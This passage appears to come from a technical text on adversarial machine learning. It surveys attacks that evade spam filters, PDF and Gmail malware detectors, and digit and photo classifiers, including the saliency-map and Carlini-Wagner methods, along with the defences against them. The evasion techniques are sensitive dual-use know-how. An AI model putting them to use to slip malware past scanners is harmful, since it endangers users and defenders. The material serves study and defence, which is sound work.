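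They proved that, against a filter that adds up word weights, the final message differs from the desired spam by at most twice as many words as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would lower the spam score more than some two of the current changes combined, and the algorithm would have found that swap. In tests on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the number of changes was within 17% of the optimum more than half the time and never more than 50% above it. The median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words to try. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the algorithm never found a starting point.

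A spammer sending millions of messages would rather have one list of words that gets most of them past the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words such a list needs to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with known spam, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
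| Takes the first words that help, 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Searches for the best words, 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much existing spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but a spammer who could send test messages needed fewer words to defeat it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Retraining on attacked messages restored both filters to about their original performance, but that test reused the same word lists, and a spammer could search for new ones. Lowd and Meek hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could search.

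### Lowering a detector's score

These attacks suit linear filters, in which each word has one fixed weight. In a nonlinear detector, each feature's effect depends on the others' values, and for a time this seemed to protect such detectors from evasion. As Biggio and Roli recount, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that the most aggressive evasion they could devise against their nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector's complexity made it robust, but Biggio and Roli's group suspected that the attack was too simple and asked what would happen if the attacker followed the gradient, the direction in which a function changes fastest.

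Šrndić and Laskov joined them in testing this. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, considered detectors that compute a score g(x), which is positive for inputs they label malicious and negative for inputs they label legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that gives

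the lowest g(x), subject to distance(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The attacker keeps lowering the score after it becomes negative, because otherwise the defender could catch the sample by moving the threshold slightly. An attacker who does not know g trains a surrogate and lowers the surrogate's score for the sample instead.

This search can fail because training constrains g only near the training examples. Elsewhere in the space, g may take almost any value, and a descent that leads there may end at a point that the detector still labels malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term and minimised

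F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n examples xᵢ that the detector labels harmless. The function k equals 1 when x matches an example and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by h. The sum is therefore large where harmless examples are dense, and λ sets how strongly the attack moves the sample towards them. Biggio and colleagues called this term the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

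A detector with a single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has learned from one harmless example at 0 and one malicious example at 4, and computes the score

g(x) = 0.2 + e^(−(x−4)²) − e^(−x²).

The score is negative only between about −1.27 and 1.27, around the harmless example. An attacker has a malicious file at 4.5. Moving the file right, away from the malicious example, lowers its score, but the score levels off at 0.2, so the file keeps the label "malicious" however far the attacker moves it.

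With λ = 10 and h = 5, the added mimicry term is −10e^(−|x|/5). At x = 4.5, it pulls the file left with a strength of 0.81, slightly more than the 0.78 with which the score alone pushes it right. The file therefore moves left past the malicious example, and it enters the harmless region if the budget allows a move of at least 3.23. Its score rises from 0.98 to 1.2 before it falls.

If the constant in the formula were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the detector would label all the space far from both examples harmless, and descent alone would succeed. Whether descent alone succeeds therefore depends on which class the detector assigns to regions where it had no training data. An attacker who uses a surrogate has another reason to avoid these regions. The surrogate and the real detector probably agree near real examples, but they may disagree where neither had any data. Mimicry moves the sample to where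 most examples of the target class lie. The surrogate is more reliable there, but reaching that region usually requires a larger change.

### A 3 changed towards a 7

Biggio and colleagues illustrated the difference with handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 100 images of 3s and 7s. An SVM places the boundary between classes as far as it can from the nearest examples of each. They then altered a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. The absolute changes to all the pixels could add up to 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Each of the 500 steps changed the image by 10 grey levels.

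Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly, and the classifier reliably labelled the image a 7 although it hardly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. This resemblance is a drawback for digits, because an image that imitates real 7s well enough is a 7. But a malicious file remains malicious however closely it resembles a harmless one, as long as it still does its harm.

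### The experiment with PDF files

PDF files can contain scripts and other embedded programs, which makes them a popular way to deliver malware. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and randomly split them into equal training and test sets five times. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, and measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added keywords, up to a maximum of 50.

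They tried three kinds of detector: a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The SVM with an RBF kernel scores an input by its distances to training examples, so its boundary can be curved.

| Detector | Attack on the score alone | Effect of adding mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Nearly always succeeds with 5 to 10 added keywords | Less success for the same number of keywords |
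| SVM with RBF kernel | Needs more keywords than the linear SVM | Markedly more success in some settings |
| Neural network | Stops early on most files | Much more success |

Against the linear SVM, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the limit of 100, then moved on to the next. The mimicry term only made this route longer. The neural network seemed much more robust at first, but this was due to a weakness of the attack. The network's score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the search had no slope to follow. Adding the mimicry term provided one, and the attack then succeeded far more often. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust were vulnerable too.

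In a second set of tests, the attacker did not know the trained detector or its training data. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 files labeled by the real detector, a fifth as many files as the real detector was trained on. Without mimicry, the success rates were only slightly lower than with full knowledge. The attacker still knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, so the attack was far from fully black-box.

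### The file must still work

The search changes keyword counts, but the attacker has to send a file. Removing an embedded object from a PDF can easily corrupt it, while the format makes it simple to add objects in a new version of the document. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed counts to rise but not fall. With two keywords and a budget of five changes, this reduces the possible combinations of counts, including the original, from 61 to 21. The share of combinations that remain available shrinks as the number of keywords grows, because each count the attacker changes can move in only one direction instead of two.

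The limit can also make perfect imitation impossible. If harmless files seldom contain a keyword that the malicious code requires, the attacker cannot reduce its count to a typical value. Biggio and colleagues suggested that defenders could use this by drawing the learned boundary tightly around known harmless files, so that the classifier labels files unlike any in its training data as malicious. The attacker would then have to imitate harmless files closely while keeping the exploit working. The researchers expected such a detector to flag more harmless files by mistake.

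Other detectors use features that are harder to translate back into a file, such as counts of short overlapping byte sequences, where one edit changes several counts. An attacker can avoid the translation by editing the file itself at every step. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes a genetic algorithm that does this by adding and deleting parts of the file and keeping the variants that do best against the detector. The algorithm does not need gradients, but it may need a great many queries to the detector.

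In other respects, malware authors have more freedom than the attackers in most image studies. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that malware authors can write any program that delivers the harmful payload. They have no reason to start from a random existing sample or to keep the change small, and some already encrypt their code and vary the part that decrypts it. Whether a file is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, not on how similar it is to an earlier version. Limiting the number of changes is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but real attackers face no such limit.

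Gmail sends attachments to different malware scanners according to their file type, which a neural network called Magika helps to identify. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked this network, which distinguished 113 file types and read only 1,536 bytes of each file. When they could change any of those bytes, five changes were enough for 90% success. When they had to keep the file valid and its function intact, they needed 13 changes for the same success rate, which is still very few. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of files, and the second covered only seven common formats.

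Magika had many classes, and the attacker could use any wrong type that sent the file to an unsuitable scanner. An untargeted error in one component could therefore achieve the attacker's goal for the whole system, which was to get the file delivered. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and it arrived. They demonstrated this only once, and had to get past other checks by other means.

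### What real attackers do

Criminals have reason to evade detectors, but there is little evidence that they compute gradients to do it. The position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by academic and industry researchers, concluded that real attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. One of its three case studies concerns the crudely altered phishing pages mentioned earlier.

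The history of spam fits this conclusion. Around 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, where text filters could not detect them. Defenders responded by extracting text from the images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. The spammers did not need to estimate any filter's boundary, because they moved the message to a place the filter did not examine.

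Later work has not overturned the finding. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were very few cases in which real adversaries had used gradients to cause a specific harm to a deployed system. They noted the usual explanation, that another method is nearly always easier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is also true for network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, the features constrain one another, and simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. But its evidence about how real attackers behave comes from the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. The evidence is also incomplete, because a file that gets past a detector contains no record of how its maker chose the changes, and defenders may never examine it.

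Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail used the same ones in production, so an attacker could compute exact gradients on their own computer. Fooling Magika was also much easier than hiding malware from the specialised scanner behind it. Nasr and colleagues found that replacing the published model with a retrained copy cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but that an attacker could regain much of that success by training several surrogate models. They then developed a stronger defence, which Google deployed. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

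## Handwritten digits changed into every other digit

An attacker who alters a handwritten digit can choose among nine target classes, whereas a malware author has only one, "harmless". The ten digits make 90 pairs of source and target, and some pairs may be much harder than others. Papernot and colleagues made the first systematic study of all 90, in the same 2015 paper as the AND network. They wanted to change as few pixels as possible, however much each one changed, so their attack, usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, keeps the L0 size small.

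They attacked a version of LeNet, an early network design for reading digits, which they trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Each image shows a white digit on a black background and has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each digit, turns the ten logits into probabilities and returns the most probable digit. It labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly.

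### How the attack chooses pixels

The attacker first computes the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel, giving a table of 7,840 numbers called the Jacobian. Each number is the rate at which one digit's score changes as one pixel gets brighter. Anyone who knows the network's weights can compute the table with the chain rule, working from the first layer to the last. Because the table lists the effects on each class separately, the attacker can look for pixels that raise one digit's score and lower the others. The fast gradient sign method instead uses the derivative of the loss, which combines these effects into one number per pixel.

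For a given target class, let a be the derivative of the target's score with respect to a pixel, and let b be the sum of the derivatives of the other nine scores. The saliency map gives the pixel the value

a × |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and 0 otherwise.

Brightening a pixel with a high value should raise the target class's score and lower the total score of the other classes. A pixel that would do only one of these gets a value of 0.

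If the map used probabilities, which always add up to 1, b would always equal −a, and the map would rank pixels by a². It uses logits instead, which have no fixed total, so a pixel can raise the target's score and the other scores at the same time, and the map has to check a and b separately. Papernot and colleagues chose logits because the derivatives of the probabilities took extreme values, which made the map less reliable.

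Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. The paper gives this example:

| Pixels brightened | Effect on target's score (a) | Effect on the other scores (b) | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Alone, the first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other scores, and the second because it slightly lowers the target's score. Together they easily meet both conditions. Larger groups would offer more choice, but an image of this size already has 306,936 pairs, and the attack has to compare them at every step.

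The attacker turns both pixels of the best pair fully white, removes them from the list of available pixels and recomputes the table for the new image. These steps repeat until the network returns the target label, the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, or no available pixels are left. The attack never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

### 270,000 attempts

In a first test, Papernot and colleagues took one image of each digit and tried to make the classifier assign it to each of the other nine, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, with between 2 and 108 pixels changed.

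They then attacked 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets, again with all nine targets, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack changed pixels in pairs and could change at most 14.5% of them, or 112 pixels. The network returned the target label in 97.10% of attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each image took less than a second to make. Raising the limit made little difference to the success rate.

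The success rate was 97.05% on both the training and test images, so learning an image's correct label did not protect the network against altered versions of that image.

The attack can also turn pixels black instead, erasing parts of the strokes. With no limit, this also worked for all 90 pairs in the first test, but it succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts in a larger test. Papernot and colleagues suggested that erasing strokes removes information the network needs to assign any class. Another likely reason is that most of each image is already black, which leaves the attacker far fewer pixels to change. The erased pixels seemed harder to notice than added white specks.

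### Why some digits are harder to reach

When the attack could only brighten pixels, 1 and 7 were very hard target classes, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy ones. The easy source classes were 1, 7 and 9, and the hard ones were 0, 2 and 8. This suggests that turning a 1 into an 8 is usually much easier than turning an 8 into a 1.

Some of this asymmetry probably comes from the attack rather than the network. An attacker who can only add white can draw the loops of an 8 onto a 1 but can't erase them from an 8. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) provides some support for this, reporting that a different digit network labelled an all-black image 1 and an all-white image 8. If LeNet did the same, adding white would generally move an image away from 1 and towards 8. Carlini and Wagner's attacks could both brighten and darken pixels. In their published examples,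 the most visible change turned a 7 into a 6, even though 7 had been an easy source for the saliency-map attack. This is a single image, so it is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the attack.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the network's probabilities during the attacks. For the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped assigning the source label. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of pixels for every pair, so most of the difference between pairs came from leaving the source class. The researchers linked this difference to the network being more confident in some digits than in others.

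The classifier's confidence in the source class can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same whichever target the attacker chooses, and some targets were much harder than others. The target may also affect how quickly an image leaves its source class, because the attack selects pixels by their effect on the target's score and on the total score of the other nine classes. When the target is a 1, the most effective pixels may lower that total without lowering the source's score much.

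### Measuring hardness

The average number of changed pixels is a poor measure of difficulty by itself. If the attack worked only on the easiest tenth of the images for some pair, the average over its successes could be low although the pair was very hard. Papernot and colleagues therefore combined the size of the change with the success rate. They defined the hardness of reaching target t from source s as

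H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average percentage of pixels changed at that rate. To estimate it, they ran the attack under nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, with 9,000 attempts for each. Each limit gives one point on a graph of ε against τ, and H is the area under the line that joins the points.

For example, suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% for one pair, with average changes of 1%, 2% and 3%. The area is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. If another pair has success rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, with average changes of 2%, 4% and 6%, its area is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6 as well, although half of the attempts still fail under the loosest limit. A pair for which every attempt failed would have a hardness of 0. The measure therefore makes sense only if nearly every attempt succeeds under the loosest limit. That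 was probably true in this experiment, since the loosest limit was 38.3% of the pixels, or 300 pixels, and 112 had been enough for 97% of attempts.

### Predicting hardness without an attack

Computing H takes thousands of attacks, and it describes pairs of classes rather than individual images. A defender would prefer to know in advance which images are vulnerable. For this purpose, Papernot and colleagues proposed the "adversarial distance" of an image X from a target class t:

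A(X, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with a value above 0 in the saliency map) / 784.

The map is for the unaltered image, so it only has to be calculated once. When A is close to 1, the attack has few useful first changes to make. In practice, the researchers counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. They averaged the distance for each pair of classes over 1,000 images, and the averages formed a pattern similar to the hardness values.

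A defender can therefore use the measure to forecast, with little computation, which digits this attack will most easily turn into which others. The measure is less useful for judging a single image, because it counts the pixels that help the attack but ignores how much each one helps. An image with 200 weak pixels has a distance of 0.74 and one with 10 very powerful pixels has a distance of 0.99, but the second might be easier to attack. The paper compares only averages for pairs of classes, so it doesn't establish how well the measure predicts the result for a single image.

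Papernot and colleagues also suggested measuring a network's robustness by the smallest A over a large set of images and targets. But even a distance of 1 means only that this attack cannot make a first change to the image. A defence could distort the derivatives enough to block the attack without moving the learned boundary closer to the true one. Carlini and Wagner later studied a defence that stopped the saliency-map attack but not their own attacks.

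### What people read in the altered digits

These success rates depend only on the label the network assigns. To find out whether the true class had stayed the same, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Judged to be digits | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
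| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to about 14% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than about 14% changed | not given | 71% |

The exact threshold was 14.29%, or 112 pixels, which was the most the attack could change in the main experiment. All successful images in that experiment therefore belong in the middle row.

People read the digits better when the attack changed each chosen pixel less. When the change in brightness was 0.7 or smaller, they did about as well as on the originals. But with smaller changes, the attack had to alter more pixels.

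The 97.10% includes every image that got the target label, even if people could no longer recognize the original digit. If people read 90% of those images correctly, only about 87% of all attempts fooled the classifier without also misleading people. This rough estimate may be too low, since the people in the study saw images with various amounts of change, while a typical successful attack changed only 32 pixels. People also misread nearly 5% of the unaltered digits, so the attack caused only about half of the misreadings.

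The paper doesn't report which digits people saw when they misread an image. If they saw the target digit, the network's answer was correct and the attack had failed. If they disagreed with one another or saw no digit at all, the image had no clear true class. The 90% average also doesn't show whether nearly everyone misread the same few images or a few people misread each image.

Counting changed pixels can't replace this check. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits with the opposite aim of making people see a different digit. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then copied over parts of the difference between the two images and kept the smallest change that seemed to work. They showed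 the results to 40 people. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the people who judged them agreed on a new digit. The median change in those 55 images was 25 pixels, fewer than the 32 that the saliency-map attack changed on average.

So limiting an attack to changing 32 pixels doesn't guarantee that an image's true class stays the same. The saliency-map attack may still have left the true class of its images unchanged, because it selected pixels for their effect on a network, not on people.

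Defences against adversarial examples can also make a network miss real changes of digit. When Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on altered images that people now read as a different digit, an ordinary network's label matched the people's 80% of the time, while the labels of five networks with various defences matched only 27% to 58% of the time. A network that keeps its label through every change of 25 pixels will be wrong whenever such a change produces another digit. Its learned region for the source class then extends past the true boundary, so the defence removes some mismatches with human labels but creates others.

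### Images with no source class

Papernot and colleagues also ran their attack on an entirely black image, once for each target digit. A black image isn't a digit, so it has no source class, and they called this goal targeted misclassification. In the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, the target digit was clearly recognisable, so the network made no error in giving those images the target label. Papernot and colleagues took this resemblance as a sign that the saliency map finds the pixels that matter for each class.

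Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on their own network with stronger attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable. The earlier resemblance may therefore have come from unnecessary pixels that the saliency-map attack added.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already produced many such images, which they called fooling images. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changed a collection of images and kept the one with the highest confidence so far for each class. One version changed pixels individually and produced images like television static. Another evolved formulas that computed each pixel's brightness or colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

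A LeNet network that misread only 0.94% of real digits labelled both the static and the patterned images as digits with 99.99% confidence. The static images reached this confidence in fewer than 50 rounds of evolution, and the patterned images in only a few. The patterned images often had some feature of the target digit, such as vertical bars for a 1, but they didn't look like digits.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Static was less effective against it. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was about 22%, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. Patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

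One defence is to add a class for images that are not digits. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 fooling images into an eleventh class, retrained LeNet, evolved new fooling images against the retrained network and added some of those to the class as well. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution could still produce images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The same defence worked much better for photographs, where one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. The researchers suspected that a network can distinguish artificial patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

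Nguyen and colleagues' explanation resembles the earlier one for the robot's blind spots. The learned region for a digit can extend far beyond the real examples, and a fooling image can be deep inside it. An altered digit usually starts much closer to the boundary and crosses it only slightly. They suggested that a model might be less confident about fooling images if it also estimated how likely an input was to occur. They couldn't test this because such models didn't yet work well on large collections of photographs.

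Researchers have disagreed about how much fooling images matter for security. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues considered them less serious because people would not assign them to any of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues worried that someone could present noise to a security system in place of a face, fingerprint or voice, and that people nearby might not realise it was an attack. The survey's argument is stronger where a person checks the inputs and would reject one that looked like static. If the sensor is unattended, the attacker gains nothing by making the input look like a real member of another class.

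### Stronger attacks and defences

The saliency-map attack no longer gives a good estimate of how few pixels an attacker needs to change. Carlini and Wagner compared two versions of it with their L0 attack on 1,000 MNIST test images, with no limit on the number of changed pixels. The table gives the average number of pixels each attack changed.

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
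|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, using logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| Saliency map, using probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |

The saliency-map figures for random targets are higher than the original average of 32, perhaps because the network was different and the attack could continue past 112 pixels. The saliency-map attack builds up a set of pixels to change, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack starts with every pixel in the set and repeatedly removes one that contributes little.

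Part of the saliency map's inefficiency comes from adding up the other nine scores with equal weight. Carlini and Wagner gave the example of a pixel that would raise the target's score by 10 and the least likely class's score by 15. The map rejects the pixel, even though the network may have almost no chance of choosing the least likely class. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) addresses this by giving less weight to the derivatives of low-probability classes. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduces more flexible variants of the method, including one that works without a chosen target and another that also selects whether to brighten or darken pixels.

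The search over pairs becomes impractical for larger images. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so the attack would have to compare about 36 billion pairs at every step. When Carlini and Wagner searched single pixels instead, the success rate fell sharply.

The attack also relies on derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, even though it turns pixels fully white. Many later attacks have a similar weakness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well derivatives predict the effect of changing one pixel completely. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from a standard benchmark, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two networks trained to resist attacks on a few pixels, it was negative. The paper's attack uses derivatives to suggest changes but keeps a change only if it brings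 the image closer to an error. In 17 of 18 tests, this attack was stronger than the usual combination of three attacks or within one percentage point of it, and it needed less than half of the combination's maximum computation.

Other researchers have found ways to minimise the number of changed features directly. A count can't guide gradient descent, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation, in which a feature that changes by δ counts as

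δ²/(δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The optimiser can therefore gradually shrink the less useful changes, and the attack sets the smallest ones to zero. With a large enough budget, the attack succeeded on every image. But at the fixed budgets in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it and another older attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as the combination of three attacks.

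In 2015, Papernot and colleagues noticed that altered digits could be detected because differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels were always larger in them than in ordinary digits, but they saw no reason to expect this test to work on other kinds of data. They also tried defending the classifier with a small amount of adversarial training, adding 18,000 altered digits to the training set. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%, which would be an increase from about 32 to 43.

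More recent defences train networks against strong attacks on a few pixels. How well they seem to work depends heavily on the attack used to test them. In the 2026 paper's tests of two networks trained this way, 75% to 84% of the images withstood a gradient-based attack of the kind used in training, but only 35% to 61% withstood a random search, which doesn't use gradients.

These recent tests count any wrong label as a success, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 97.10% for chosen labels.

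## Photographs given any chosen label, and a defence that failed

An attacker has many more labels to choose from with photographs than with digits. AlexNet, for example, has 1,000. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs of other things until AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

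They wanted the smallest change r, measured by its L2 size, that would make the network give the image x + r the target label t. A label can't guide a gradual search, because it stays the same until it suddenly switches. They therefore minimised a smoother quantity,

c × |r| + loss(x + r, t),

while keeping every pixel between black and white. The loss for t is typically −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the network gives to t, so it is large when pₜ is close to 0. The constant c is the price of changing the image. If c is too high, the best solution barely alters the image and the label stays the same. If c is too low, the search reaches t but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried a range of values to find the smallest change that worked.

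The researchers found misclassified images very close to every image they tried, on every network. They had expected a network to give such similar images the same label, since a tiny change doesn't normally alter what a picture shows. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers were most surprised that some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

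They suggested that errors might be extremely rare but lie near virtually every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. The comparison can't be literally true, because a network's scores vary continuously. If an image's top class leads by a clear margin, every image close enough to it gets the same label. But the thin bands of errors on the sphere show that errors can be both very rare and close to most inputs.

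### Gradient attacks with a chosen target

The search for the ostrich images was slow. The fast gradient sign method needs only one step, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give a version of it for a chosen label. Let J(x, k) be the network's loss for image x and label k, and let ∇J be the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. For an image of source class s, the two versions are

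untargeted: x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, s))

targeted: x′ = x − ε × sign(∇J(x, t)).

The plus sign raises the loss for the correct label, which moves the image away from s in whatever direction seems easiest. The minus sign lowers the loss for the target, which moves the image towards t.

The iterated version takes many small steps of size α and computes the derivatives again after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α × sign(∇J(xₙ, t))).

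If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the Clip function moves it back to exactly ε away. Taking gradient steps and clipping after each one is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). With ε set to 16 grey levels, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one level each.

The small steps matter much more when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner compared both versions on Inception v3, another network with 1,000 classes. The one-step method could always cause some error, but even with many step sizes tried, it reached a randomly chosen target for only 2% of images and the least likely class for none. The iterated method reached the random target for 99% of images and the least likely class for 98%. This is probably because the derivatives at the original image describe the network's behaviour only nearby, so they can be used to find a way out of the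 source region but are unreliable for reaching one particular region farther away.

The least likely class became a common target after the same three Google and OpenAI researchers used it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet, the photograph collection these networks are trained on, has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability produces more serious errors, such as labelling a dog an aeroplane.

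### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change but compared seven ways of expressing the goal. The best produced changes about a third as large as the worst. For the L2 size, their attack minimises

|x′ − x|² + c × f(x′),

where f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

Here c multiplies the label term rather than the size of the change, so a larger c puts more emphasis on reaching the target. The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how far the target's logit should exceed the highest other logit.

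Suppose a network has three classes and an attacker wants it to label a photograph of a dog "ostrich". The table shows f for the original image and two altered versions.

| Image | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Ostrich logit | f if κ = 0 | f if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Altered | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Altered further | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

For the original, the largest other logit is 6, so f is 6 − 1 = 5. In the next row, "wolf" has a higher logit than "dog", so the difference is now "wolf" minus "ostrich", or 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. If κ is 0, f can't go below 0, so once "ostrich" leads, the attack can improve only by making the change to the image smaller. If κ is 2, f keeps falling until "ostrich" leads by 2. Attackers use a larger κ when they want the network to be more confident in the wrong label, usually so that the image will also fool other models.

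To see what c does, suppose the first altered image differs from the original by an L2 distance of 0.6, so the size term is 0.36, and κ is 0. With c = 1, the total is 5 for the original and 0.36 for the altered image, which is much better. With c = 0.05, the total is 0.25 for the original and still 0.36 for the altered image, so the search would leave the image unchanged or make a smaller change that doesn't reach the target. In tests on digits, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but then the changes were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that worked.

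The older loss, based on probabilities, makes it hard to find a suitable c. As an image moves towards an adversarial version, the target's logit rises fairly steadily, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one in a million at the original image and one half at the altered one. So a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large near the end, when the attack should be keeping the change small.

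The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Simply cutting off values outside this range can leave the search stuck, because a pixel that has gone well past the limit has a derivative of zero, and nothing shows that it should come back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

and searched over w, which can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid. A w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of 2 gives about 0.98. An image file also stores only 256 levels of brightness, so they rounded the result and, if rounding had spoiled the attack, adjusted individual pixels until it worked again.

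The L-infinity version needed a different size term because L-infinity size depends only on the largest change. Its derivative shows how to shrink that one pixel's change but not others that are almost as large, so the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes had fallen below it.

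### Results on three sets of images

As in their comparison with the saliency-map attack, Carlini and Wagner reported a best, average and worst case, meaning the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. For ImageNet, the table instead uses an untargeted attack as the best case and the least likely class as the worst. All sizes are averages on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and measure | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
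|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

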